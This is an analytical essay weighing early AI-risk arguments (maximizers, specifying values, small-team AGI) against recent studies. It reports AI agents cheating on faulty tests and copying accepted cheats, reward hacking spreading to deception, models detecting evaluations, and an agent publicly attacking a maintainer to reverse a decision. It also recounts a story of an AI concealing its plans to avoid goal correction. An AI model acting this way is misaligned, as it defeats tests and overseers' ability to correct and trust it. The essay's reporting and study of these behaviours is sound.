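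That conclusion goes further than the measurements. The formula gives the share of error that is random, not the amount of error. A model that fails at random once in ten thousand attempts scores close to 1. It would be far better at pursuing a goal than a model that gets half the questions wrong, but the second model scores 0 if it repeats the same wrong answer to each of those questions every time. The forum post *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* drew replies from two of the researchers. One granted that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they measured and that some of their writing overstated what it meant for alignment, especially of superintelligence. The other defended the central finding about length and argued that measured trends predict future systems better than thought experiments do.

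One commenter defended the early writers by saying that their argument never depended on any existing system. The commenter argued that an AI that can plan, carry out and adapt long projects has to be coherent in some sense, whatever its design, and that companies are trying to build such an AI. This is a fair reading of the original argument, but it means that no experiment on a present-day model could count against that argument.

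Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their study was limited to tasks with correct answers and to models whose training, they believed, had rewarded roughly the right things. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models become more capable.

### Agents that cheat

Reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, is the clearest case of training or testing that rewards the wrong thing. At first sight it looks like maximizer behavior, since the agent pursues the score and ignores what people wanted.

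*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could see one another's earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

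Those figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Accepted cheats also led to more cheating by the other OpenAI models and two small open models, though the effect was not always as strong. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

An agent set on passing the tests would have had much the same reason to cheat when it was alone, though it may not have known that cheating would work. In one experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among team agents that had no such sentence and no earlier work to look at, 4 of 68 cheated. A score-maximizer might well react like that, but it would have little reason to copy work that had just failed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that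 saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission and also learn a method from the example. Both explanations fit the results better than a fixed desire for a high score.

The habit also carried over only weakly to new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 percent versus 32 percent). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent. The experiments covered only one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results cannot show how often cheating starts by itself in ordinary use.

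Agents in the same group can also behave in opposite ways. In a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, 14 percent cheated after being told not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. About 24 percent checked for false proofs and warned the others, according to the technology site tbreak.

More worryingly, MacDiarmid and colleagues report in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that when a model learned to reward hack, or cheat on its tasks, during reinforcement learning, its scores for deception and other misbehavior rose at the same time, even on tests unrelated to those tasks. Two of Anthropic's released Claude models showed no misbehavior on the same tests.

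The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct. Telling the model during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable countered the spread from cheating to other bad conduct. If they are right, the model deceived because it had learned to act like the kind of character who cheats, and such characters also lie. A maximizer would instead have worked out that deception would serve some goal. The learned behavior is also dangerous, but it calls for different remedies.

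### Does reinforcement learning bring the maximizer back?

*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that language models may be poor maximizers because they were first trained to imitate people, who are also poor maximizers. It warns that models may behave less like people as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards results. AlphaZero was trained in a similar way, and it mastered board games with strategies that people found alien.

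In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave the same 76 prompts to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a fairly small open model, saved at different points in its training. Another model judged whether each answer contained reasoning typical of power-seeking, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving people. The share of answers that did was 25 percent after the model had trained on example answers and 38 percent after it had trained on preferred answers. It peaked at 46 percent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12 percent by the end. In a larger model of the same family, the share fell from 36 percent after training on example answers to 22 percent after reinforcement learning.

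So reinforcement learning does not always make a model talk more like a power-seeker. The rates are uncertain, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers. The prompts also tested only what the model wrote, not how it acted. The model trained on problems with checkable answers, while the warning applies most to long projects in which money, access or time would help. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that their kind of training may push models toward open-ended power-seeking less than broader kinds do.

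Ajayi and colleagues found tentative evidence in the other direction. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text passed their consistency test 10 percent of the time, while the fully trained version passed 79.5 percent of the time with reasoning switched off. Later training seems to have made the model's preferences much more consistent. But the researchers had to score the first version by a different method, and the later training included more than reinforcement learning.

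The claim that long tasks are pushing models back toward maximization is therefore unsettled. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, and cheating can spread to other behavior, but neither amounts to a stable goal that the model pursues everywhere. The finding that errors scatter more over longer runs is weak evidence against the claim. A proper test, which none of these experiments ran, would train one model on longer and longer tasks and check at each stage whether it pursued the same goals in unrelated settings.

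### The verdict on the maximizer

The maximizer assumption has failed as a description of how capable AI behaves by default. Models that reason well and carry out long programming tasks have preferences that shift with the task and do not motivate them to work harder. Whether they cheat depends heavily on what their teammates got away with. The early writers could reply that they meant far more capable AI. They may still be right about such systems, because the pressure toward consistency that Grace described could grow as companies train models to work alone for longer. The assumption is therefore *narrowed*. Maximization is one possible end point of AI development, but nobody has shown that it is the usual one.

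Researchers were right to stop planning around the assumption that AI would behave like a maximizer, though some of their reasons were weak. AI Frontiers rightly remarked that it is hard to imagine a current chatbot obsessively recounting paperclips, but a model that learned from human writing will sound human whether or not it has a hidden goal. Experiments provide better reasons, and most of them date from 2026.

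Those who changed their plans were right to do so, but they should keep testing models. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse to future changes in their own values, as early writers predicted a maximizer would be. The researchers stress that this does not mean current models resist such changes. The finding is still a good reason to repeat these tests on each new generation of models, particularly those that companies train for long projects.

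## The assumption that human values would have to be written in by hand

An AI that pursues goals has to get them from somewhere, and early writers thought it would be very hard to give a machine goals that matched what people value. Critics now say that language models have proved them wrong, and the early writers reply that the critics have misread them. The dispute involves three different problems:

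- Understanding: the AI can tell what people value and predict what they will approve of.
- Specifying: people can put those values into a form a machine can use, such as a function that scores any outcome.
- Caring: the AI acts on those values, even when it could get away with doing something else.

A con artist understands very well what his victims value, but he doesn't care about it.

### Why nobody could write the list

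The best-known account of the difficulty, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), is a story about a time machine rather than an AI. The machine, called the "Outcome Pump", keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner uses a wheelchair and wants to save his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so he picks out her body with a photograph and sets the device to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each patch leaves other disasters possible, and he also cares whether she is burned or traumatized and whether someone else dies in her place. Yudkowsky concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

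In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that leaving out a single value could ruin the future. For example, a mind with nearly all human values but no dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described this as a programming problem. A programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness has to define happiness using terms that a programming language contains, and happiness isn't one of them. The programmer also can't wait until the AI is clever enough to understand what was meant, because by then it might resist any change to its goals.

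None of this meant that someone would have to write out every human value by hand. Yudkowsky's later definition, in *Complexity of value* (2016), covers only an AI that has to do the right thing "without further looking at humans". MIRI's technical agenda compared values to pictures of cats, which nobody can write a rule to pick out but a program can learn to recognize from examples. MIRI expected programmers to write the procedure by which an AI would learn values, and to make sure that those values governed its behavior.

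### The AI that made people smile

In 2013, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that makes people happy until it can produce smiles directly. The example concerned what the AI cares about. In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Amodei thought the AI's design was odd. He said it would need a detailed picture of what pleases people to make them smile in the first place, yet its programmers had given it an incredibly brittle goal. Yudkowsky again answered that the programmers had never known its goal.

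He told a longer version in a 2016 talk, in which the AI's understanding of people makes it more dangerous. The AI suggests giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. The AI then looks for ways to make brains produce their own opiates. By then it understands the programmers well enough to expect that they would change its goal if they knew what it was planning, so it keeps up its good behavior.

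In 2013 Steinhardt asked why an AI's values should be more fragile than its beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that with beliefs, "reality bites back". An AI that thinks things fall upward will make predictions that fail, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. If someone alters a tenth of its utility function, no prediction fails, and nothing in the other nine-tenths marks the change as an error. A paperclip maximizer can learn everything about people and still want only paperclips. Amodei then suggested that many dangerous AIs might also have inaccurate beliefs about the world, and so fail before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky replied that only a working AI can be safe, but that an AI can work and still be unsafe.

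Developers can arrange for feedback on values as well as on facts, even if reality may never correct the values of a finished machine left to itself. Steinhardt said in the same conversation that facts about the world cannot teach an AI values unless someone ties those values to something that produces feedback. Training on people's judgments does this by correcting a model for a cruel answer much as it does for a false one.

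Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered a similar objection ten years later. Suppose an AI wants only to calculate digits of pi, and believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to get the chance. It will score as well as an AI that shares its trainers' goals. Feedback therefore corrects the behavior that trainers can see, and the AI's goal only as far as it shows in that behavior.

### Barnett's argument

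In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI should think alignment somewhat easier than it had before. He granted from the start that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people. His argument was about specifying:

1. MIRI treated two things as hard. One was to produce a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the other was to make an AI care about maximizing it.
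2. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to moral questions, and it usually does what its users mean rather than what they literally say.
3. Anyone can get these judgments by asking. An AI might understand human values and keep silent or lie, but a function that people can consult is something they can build into another machine.
4. The judgment of an ordinary person is a fair standard, because Yudkowsky's story about the burning building locates the missing information in the owner's own brain.
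5. Specifying values has therefore turned out to be easier than MIRI implied, even if making an AI care is as hard as ever.

One of Barnett's main pieces of evidence was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then head of MIRI. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI to fail this way.

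### What MIRI's side replied

Yudkowsky said he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. The complexity of values mattered to him because all of that content has to get into the AI's preferences, and this doesn't happen just because the AI can predict what people value. He has since added a note to the burning-building story saying it concerns how much information human values contain, not what an AI could understand. Soares likewise remembered people arguing that an AI could learn about human values by reading Wikipedia, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

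Bensinger asked what Barnett's function was for, since a machine could already consult human values by asking a human, and nobody thought this solved alignment. A commenter replied that a person consulted by phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and evaluate every decision. This is an advantage in carrying out a solution, but someone still has to make the rest of the system follow the model's judgments about what is good.

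Bensinger also explained that the cauldron example was meant to show how hard it is to define even a small chore so that a machine can pursue it to the utmost without doing damage. This matters for Barnett's fourth step because a function with ordinary human judgment may be good enough to compare two plans a person might think of but still give a high score to a bizarre plan that only a very powerful search would find. How good the specification has to be depends on how hard the AI optimizes, so Barnett's case is stronger if advanced AI is not a maximizer.

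### What the old texts show

MIRI is right about understanding, since Yudkowsky, Steinhardt and Bostrom did not expect a superintelligence to lack common sense. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that his worries about superintelligence did not come from it having an inaccurate model of the world. Steinhardt made nearly the same distinction. He expected an AI to form all the categories that people care about in order to predict people, but with no "connection that ties that to actions". In a passage of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI understands that its programmers meant something else but still pursues the goal they gave it.

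Barnett is right that they also presented specification as a hard problem of its own, though they did not think it was most of the work. In 2013, Yudkowsky talked about a "meta-utility function", a rule that programmers would write to tell an AI how to work out what to value. He guessed that getting this rule right would be 10 percent of the work, and that the other 90 percent would be building an AI in which the rule kept working as the AI improved itself. Because the whole problem was so large, that 10 percent can still be very hard. Bensinger later conceded that MIRI's use of the term "value specification" had probably been needlessly confusing.

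The early writers were most clearly wrong about timing. Steinhardt predicted that companies would look for ways to give AIs goals without specifying them by hand, because their customers would want goals too complicated to write down. He mentioned programs that watched a person drive and inferred how much to value smooth, bumpy and slippery road. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had sorted the roads into types beforehand, and said he would be very impressed by a program that formed the concept of slipperiness on its own. He expected commercial AI to stay well below human levels of abstraction. When Steinhardt couldn't name anyone working on the general problem, Yudkowsky said he believed that would still be true in 30 years.

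Within ten years, companies were routinely training models on human judgments, and the models handled concepts far more abstract than slipperiness. Yudkowsky meant something more rigorous than a thumbs-up from a user, so the forecast was not entirely wrong. But Bensinger has acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky expected AI to use language as well as GPT-4 before it could match people at science. Models came to understand instructions while developers could still retrain them, which undermines Bostrom's reason for not waiting.

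Yudkowsky made a better prediction in the same exchange when he said that an AI trained to predict human approval would learn a category that included "all the ways you fool humans". In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's written guidelines. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals.

### Values written in plain English

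Developers now write values by hand, but in English, and train the model to follow the text. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic's is a constitution, which the company says it wrote primarily for Claude to read, with the reasons for each value. This approach would not have worked in the Outcome Pump thought experiment, because the device could not take instructions in English.

Models follow these documents most of the time. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 short conversations, each testing one clause of the Model Spec. In one, a developer tells the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe caution that the conversations are simple and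 everyday, with no attempt to trick the model, and that OpenAI had changed the document since training the older models.

Training a model on a constitution can also affect behavior that the training never covered. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for a model on synthetic writing consistent with a constitution. The writing contained no harmful requests, yet the add-ons made the model better at resisting attempts to trick it into answering them. Increasing the add-ons' strength also made the model less willing to help with harmless requests.

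Some of the failures come from how the documents are worded. Ahmed and colleagues used AI judges to check 16 models against published guidelines. One clause in OpenAI's document tells the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to offer a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, even though any sensible reader of the clause would want them to. The judges had applied the clause literally, much as the Outcome Pump does with a wish.

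In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for problems in the written principles meant to guide models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, an employee about to face the board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve leading models gave substantially different responses to more than 70,000 of the requests. The researchers then used three AI judges to check five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. All five models failed the same request in 1.1 percent of a random sample, but in 5.1 percent of the requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, often because principles in the document conflicted or were ambiguous. Any two judges agreed only about 70 percent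 of the time. Models can fill many of the gaps in written principles with common sense, but they fill them differently, so part of what Yudkowsky called the hidden complexity of wishes remains even when values are described in English instead of code.

A harder problem is that the wording of a value reveals little about what training on it will do. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on 49 of them, one at a time. They then measured how far each training run shifted the model toward or away from all 66. If a model acted on a value in a share *a* of test cases before training and a larger share *a′* afterward, the shift was

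G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the training achieved. (For a decline they divided by *a* instead.) Training on a value did strengthen that value, but it also moved others. Similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these side effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value did much better, at 0.45. A developer can therefore write down exactly the value they want and still not know what else they will get.

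None of these scores settles whether a model cares. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to its constitution. Its report on Sonnet 5 found better adherence than Sonnet 4.6 had shown, but also found that the model remarked far more often that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test would get the same score as one that behaves well anyway, which is Bensinger's point about the digits of pi.

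Conduct outside tests is more informative but harder to interpret. After a volunteer rejected an AI agent's contribution to a software library, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision (Anthropic, 2026). Most current models would probably call this wrong if asked. The agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments had also read an instruction not to cheat. These cases show that good judgment in answers does not guarantee good conduct, but they don't show that the agents had a different goal of their own.

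### The verdict on written-in values

The assumption that someone would have to work out a formal theory of human values before a machine could make decent moral judgments is *refuted*. Developers got such judgments without one, by training on human writing and feedback. Whether anyone could write a scoring function safe enough for a superintelligent maximizer to pursue is a different question. It has been *bypassed*, since no company is trying to build an AI that way.

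People had good reasons to drop the idea that human values would have to be written in by hand, and MIRI itself had moved from writing values to learning them before language models arrived. But MIRI's defenders go too far when they treat the success of those models as irrelevant. That success removed an obstacle they had considered serious and gave developers an AI that can follow instructions while it is still weak enough to correct. Their claim about whether an AI would care about human values is an old one, not a retreat, and it remains open. Critics who say GPT-4's good answers refute it are responding to a claim about understanding that MIRI did not make.

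## The forecast that a small team could build AGI

In a 2011 in-person debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described how he and his colleagues tended to picture the arrival of AGI. A programming team much like the hopeful AGI projects of the day would come up with some deep insights, combine them with other scientists' published research, and work in its basement for a while until it had an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted he had stolen.

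MIRI needed something like this to be true, whatever one thinks about whether a careful team should have tried. A handful of researchers could build a safe AGI only if a handful of researchers could build an AGI at all. The forecast combines four claims:

- A few people could do the work.
- They would need little computing power.
- They would be missing only a few deep insights, not a great mass of detail.
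- Once they succeeded, nobody could catch up.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. For example, a few people might build AGI but need a warehouse full of chips, or a few insights might be enough but spread to every competitor within a month.

### Small teams and fast takeoffs

People often conflate this forecast with the forecast of a fast takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the original 2008 blog debate as one about speed, in which Hanson expected AI to transform the world over decades and Yudkowsky expected it to take somewhere between a few hours and a few years. Speed was part of the debate, but Hanson said in 2011 that growth could become very fast and that the issue was "how local will it be".

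A sudden breakthrough does not necessarily come from a small team or give its inventors a lasting lead. Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb as an invention with no slightly worse version before it, but the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people. He also cited the Wright brothers, who were a very small team, but other builders overtook them within about a decade.

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that his main argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. A slower takeoff would therefore make a small team more dependent on secrecy. Yudkowsky thought that keeping such a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of.

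### Why Yudkowsky thought a few insights would do

His evidence came mostly from the human brain. He pointed out that human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, at least 90 percent of which he took to be junk, and that its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista, though it uses its complexity far better. Chimpanzees have almost exactly the same brain areas, and the two lines separated only five million years ago, which left little time for new machinery to evolve. Yet chimpanzees don't do science, so a small difference in design had apparently made an enormous difference in ability.

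Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were missing, counting Judea Pearl's work on cause and effect as one. He based this on a comparison of what an encyclopedia of cognitive science explained with what it left unexplained. When Hanson said a few minutes later that the scenario needed a lot of powerful insights, Yudkowsky replied that it seemed more like one or two. The two estimates may be of slightly different things, but neither came from a calculation.

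He was just as informal about computing power. In 2008 he suspected that a desktop computer of the day, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind roughly as formidable as a human's. His reasons were that neurons fire only about 100 times a second and that he thought evolution had designed the brain badly. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate" with no real numbers behind it. In 2011 he said that adding people or computers would not solve the problem, and that what mattered was choosing good people and letting them do long-term research.

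He expected the first team to keep its lead because AI projects shared little with one another. He said each project wrote its own code, much as species do not exchange genes, so one project's improvements would not spread to the others. An AI could also improve its own design, which the people working for its rivals could not do with their own brains.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in 2008 with the example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. If any small group could have outpaced the rest of the world by improving its own tools, Engelbart's should have. Instead, he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have made much difference. He argued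 that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community of makers and users.

He thought minds were like cities. New York is a great city because of thousands of particular things in it, and few people would leave it for a better-planned city in the desert. In his view, an AI would likewise be capable because it knew many things. A newcomer in a basement would have to learn nearly all of them by itself, and faster than the rest of the world combined.

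Hanson also explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He argued that humans pulled ahead when language let them pass on what they had learned, and chimpanzees could not copy them. He granted that this was special, but he thought a brain in a basement would need several more advantages of that size, and he saw no reason to think they remained to be discovered.

He also didn't expect a project to keep its discoveries to itself. Employees change jobs, people talk at conferences, and companies that move to Silicon Valley accept some leaks in return for learning from other companies' leaks. A team may have thirty ideas that its rivals lack, but the rivals often have thirty of their own. Yudkowsky objected that the National Security Agency manages to keep its secrets.

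Hanson allowed one exception, the simulation of a scanned human brain on a computer. An almost correct simulation would be useless, but a correct one would have all the person's knowledge. The first team to get it right could therefore pull far ahead, provided that computers were already cheap enough to run many copies. He thought this unlikely, but it shows that he objected to the idea that a few insights could produce a sudden local lead, rather than to the possibility of such a lead.

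The audience at the trading firm Jane Street began with 45 votes for Yudkowsky's side and 40 against. It ended with 32 for and 33 against, and many more people undecided.

### Who was right about what

Events have since tested several of the things they disagreed about.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives progress? | Better algorithms | Mostly hardware cheap enough to run old methods harder | Neural networks, an old method, took off in 2012 after researchers ran a large one on graphics chips |
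| Do AI projects share their methods? | Rarely, because their designs differ too much | Yes, as designs converge and ideas leak | Nearly all leading language models use one published design, the Transformer |
| Is it promising to enter knowledge by hand? | No | Yes, and he admired Cyc, a huge database of hand-coded facts | Language models learned from ordinary text and had no need of Cyc |
| Which comes first, AI or simulated brains? | AI | Simulated brains, by a small margin | AI is far ahead |

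A reader who scored the debate's predictions in 2023 put Hanson slightly ahead, mainly because of computing power. Others disputed the scoring. One argued that today's research papers, sent back to 2008, would have helped more than today's chips, because nobody would have known what to run on the chips. That is a fair argument for the importance of algorithms, but it does little to support the forecast that a small team could build AGI, because researchers in 2008 who had those papers would have started buying as many chips as they could afford.

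The disagreement over knowledge is the hardest to judge. A language model gets much of its ability from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But it learns from that writing through one fairly simple, general procedure, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Hanson was as wrong to expect people to assemble the content piece by piece as Yudkowsky was about desktop computers.

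In September 2021 Yudkowsky conceded that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had scaled and generalized "much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". The concession was limited, because he concluded that reality could be even more extreme than he had argued. He also acknowledged that many recent results had required huge computing power, but he attributed this to the researchers' limitations rather than to anything fundamental about computer science. He may be right that a cleverer team would have needed less, but the claim failed as a forecast of what real teams would do.

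### What a language model costs to build

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mostly in 2022. The training took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. A gaming graphics card doing a hundred trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do that many. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the training cost more than $100 million. Staffs grew too. Google's 2023 report on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for the training data alone, and more than that for the infrastructure.

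Companies have since needed far more money than any basement project could raise. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) calls Anthropic's stock market listing the biggest in history.

Some developers have managed with much less. The Chinese company DeepSeek said the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and the run still used about 2,000 specialized chips. Keen Technologies, a startup trying to build AGI frugally, uses machines that would have rivaled the fastest supercomputers of 2008. Developers with small budgets also start from methods that others spent years and a great deal of money working out, as Hanson would have expected.

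Yudkowsky's estimate about desktops was for running a mind, which takes far less computing than creating one. A small language model can run on a laptop today. But a small team building AGI also has to pay to create it, and creating a new model accounts for nearly all of its cost before anyone uses it.

### Byrnes's defense of the basement

These figures describe only one way to build AI. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues to how future AI might work, thinks language models are the wrong kind of AI and that the old forecast is right about the kind that will replace them. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him, because they see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

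Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts with random settings and runs on a similar small circuit repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for the whole brain fit in the genome. The same brain design that evolved on the savannah later produced farming, science and rockets. Any of the 8 billion people alive can take up industrial design, or learn to steer a new kind of robot, without a redesigned brain. Scientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning algorithm is left to discover, and that developers of language models make up for its absence with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

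Based on his view of what the brain computes, he guesses that a human-level AGI could both learn everything from scratch and run on about one gaming graphics card. That training would take a thousandth of the computing that developers used to train language models in 2022. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten data-center chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

He estimates that getting from a seemingly irrelevant AI to a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of labor. The count starts when the new kind of AI first does something impressive, so it excludes the obscure research before that, which may take decades. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates human writing, whereas a brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding. He thinks an AI that could do that could go further with little extra work. He compares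 it to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring up to the level of a skilled human player and then easy to take far beyond it. If the researchers got stuck, they could look for tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on the brain.

He therefore expects the final stretch to take between zero and two years, even if the AI never improves itself. *AI 2027*, a scenario that also has a sharp takeoff but starts from language models, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years of research.

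The first reader to comment on the essay rejected most of this. The reader argued that someone will have an inefficient version of the new algorithm before anyone has an efficient one, and will run it on a huge cluster of chips or combine it with language models. A much bigger machine should therefore be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a superintelligence could train on a gaming card. The reader added that the core of a modern language model can also be explained in about 30 pages, yet took many years to develop. The reader also estimated that game-playing programs needed 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human's level to far above the best human.

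In reply to this kind of argument, Byrnes says that a slow takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets an AI become impressive but then holds it back through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. The commenter answers that it is efficiency, since the first working version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a brain, and closing that gap could take years.

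The commenter has the stronger argument. The brain is good evidence that a powerful learner can run on modest hardware, but much weaker evidence about how many people it takes to find one, since evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals. It also doesn't show that the first version people build would be anywhere near as efficient. Byrnes's case for little computing power is therefore stronger than his case for few people, and both depend on his prediction that language models will never reach superintelligence.

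### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, to explain how a simple idea could stay hidden for so long. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof, and he wasn't sure that billions of dollars of research would have either. Yet the proof might turn out to be elegant once someone found it.

Claude was working on it about a year later. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that an unreleased version had failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a longstanding result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

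On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof took the unusual form of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

The proof did not look elegant. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But a version posted five days after the first has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, so Byrnes may still be right about elegance.

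Byrnes looks less right about language models. In 2025 he expected them to remain research tools, like the software that programmers write code in. He used this to answer people who think language models will discover the next kind of AI themselves, saying the models would help only as other software does. That answer is weakened by Alpöge's account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), in which Claude contributed as a good collaborator would. Alpöge said he started with an easier version of the problem and steered the work toward an area where he might be able to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

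*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who noted that only a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. This is plausible for the parts of AI research that have quick, clear tests, such as making a program run faster, but less obvious for choosing which ideas to pursue. Byrnes set a different bar for AGI, which was to start a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, and we can't judge from a proof how close language models are to that.

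### Few people with a great many machines

One mathematician and one AI proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the forecast of a small team building AGI, but the AI came from a company with enormous computing resources. Grey Enlightenment's personal blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that this computing power was central to the proof and notes that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of it he used. Without that figure, nobody can say what the same proof would have cost an outsider.

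OpenAI disclosed more about its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the solution OpenAI published in September 2026. That is 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work. If such agents were as good as human researchers and could divide the work perfectly, which nobody has shown, they would finish Byrnes's 30 person-years of work in about six hours. A small group could then direct as much research as a large institute does now, but only if it could pay for the agents.

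AI companies already use their models in this way. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate.

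This supports the claim that a few people could do the work, which looked hopeless a few years ago. That claim was *bypassed* when large companies built the leading systems, but it is *open* again because of AI labor. The claim about computing power is *refuted* for language models, the most general AI systems built so far, but remains *open* for Byrnes's brain-like AI, which nobody has built. The claim about insights is *narrowed*, because a few ideas, such as the Transformer, mattered a great deal but needed years of engineering and enormous amounts of data to become useful.

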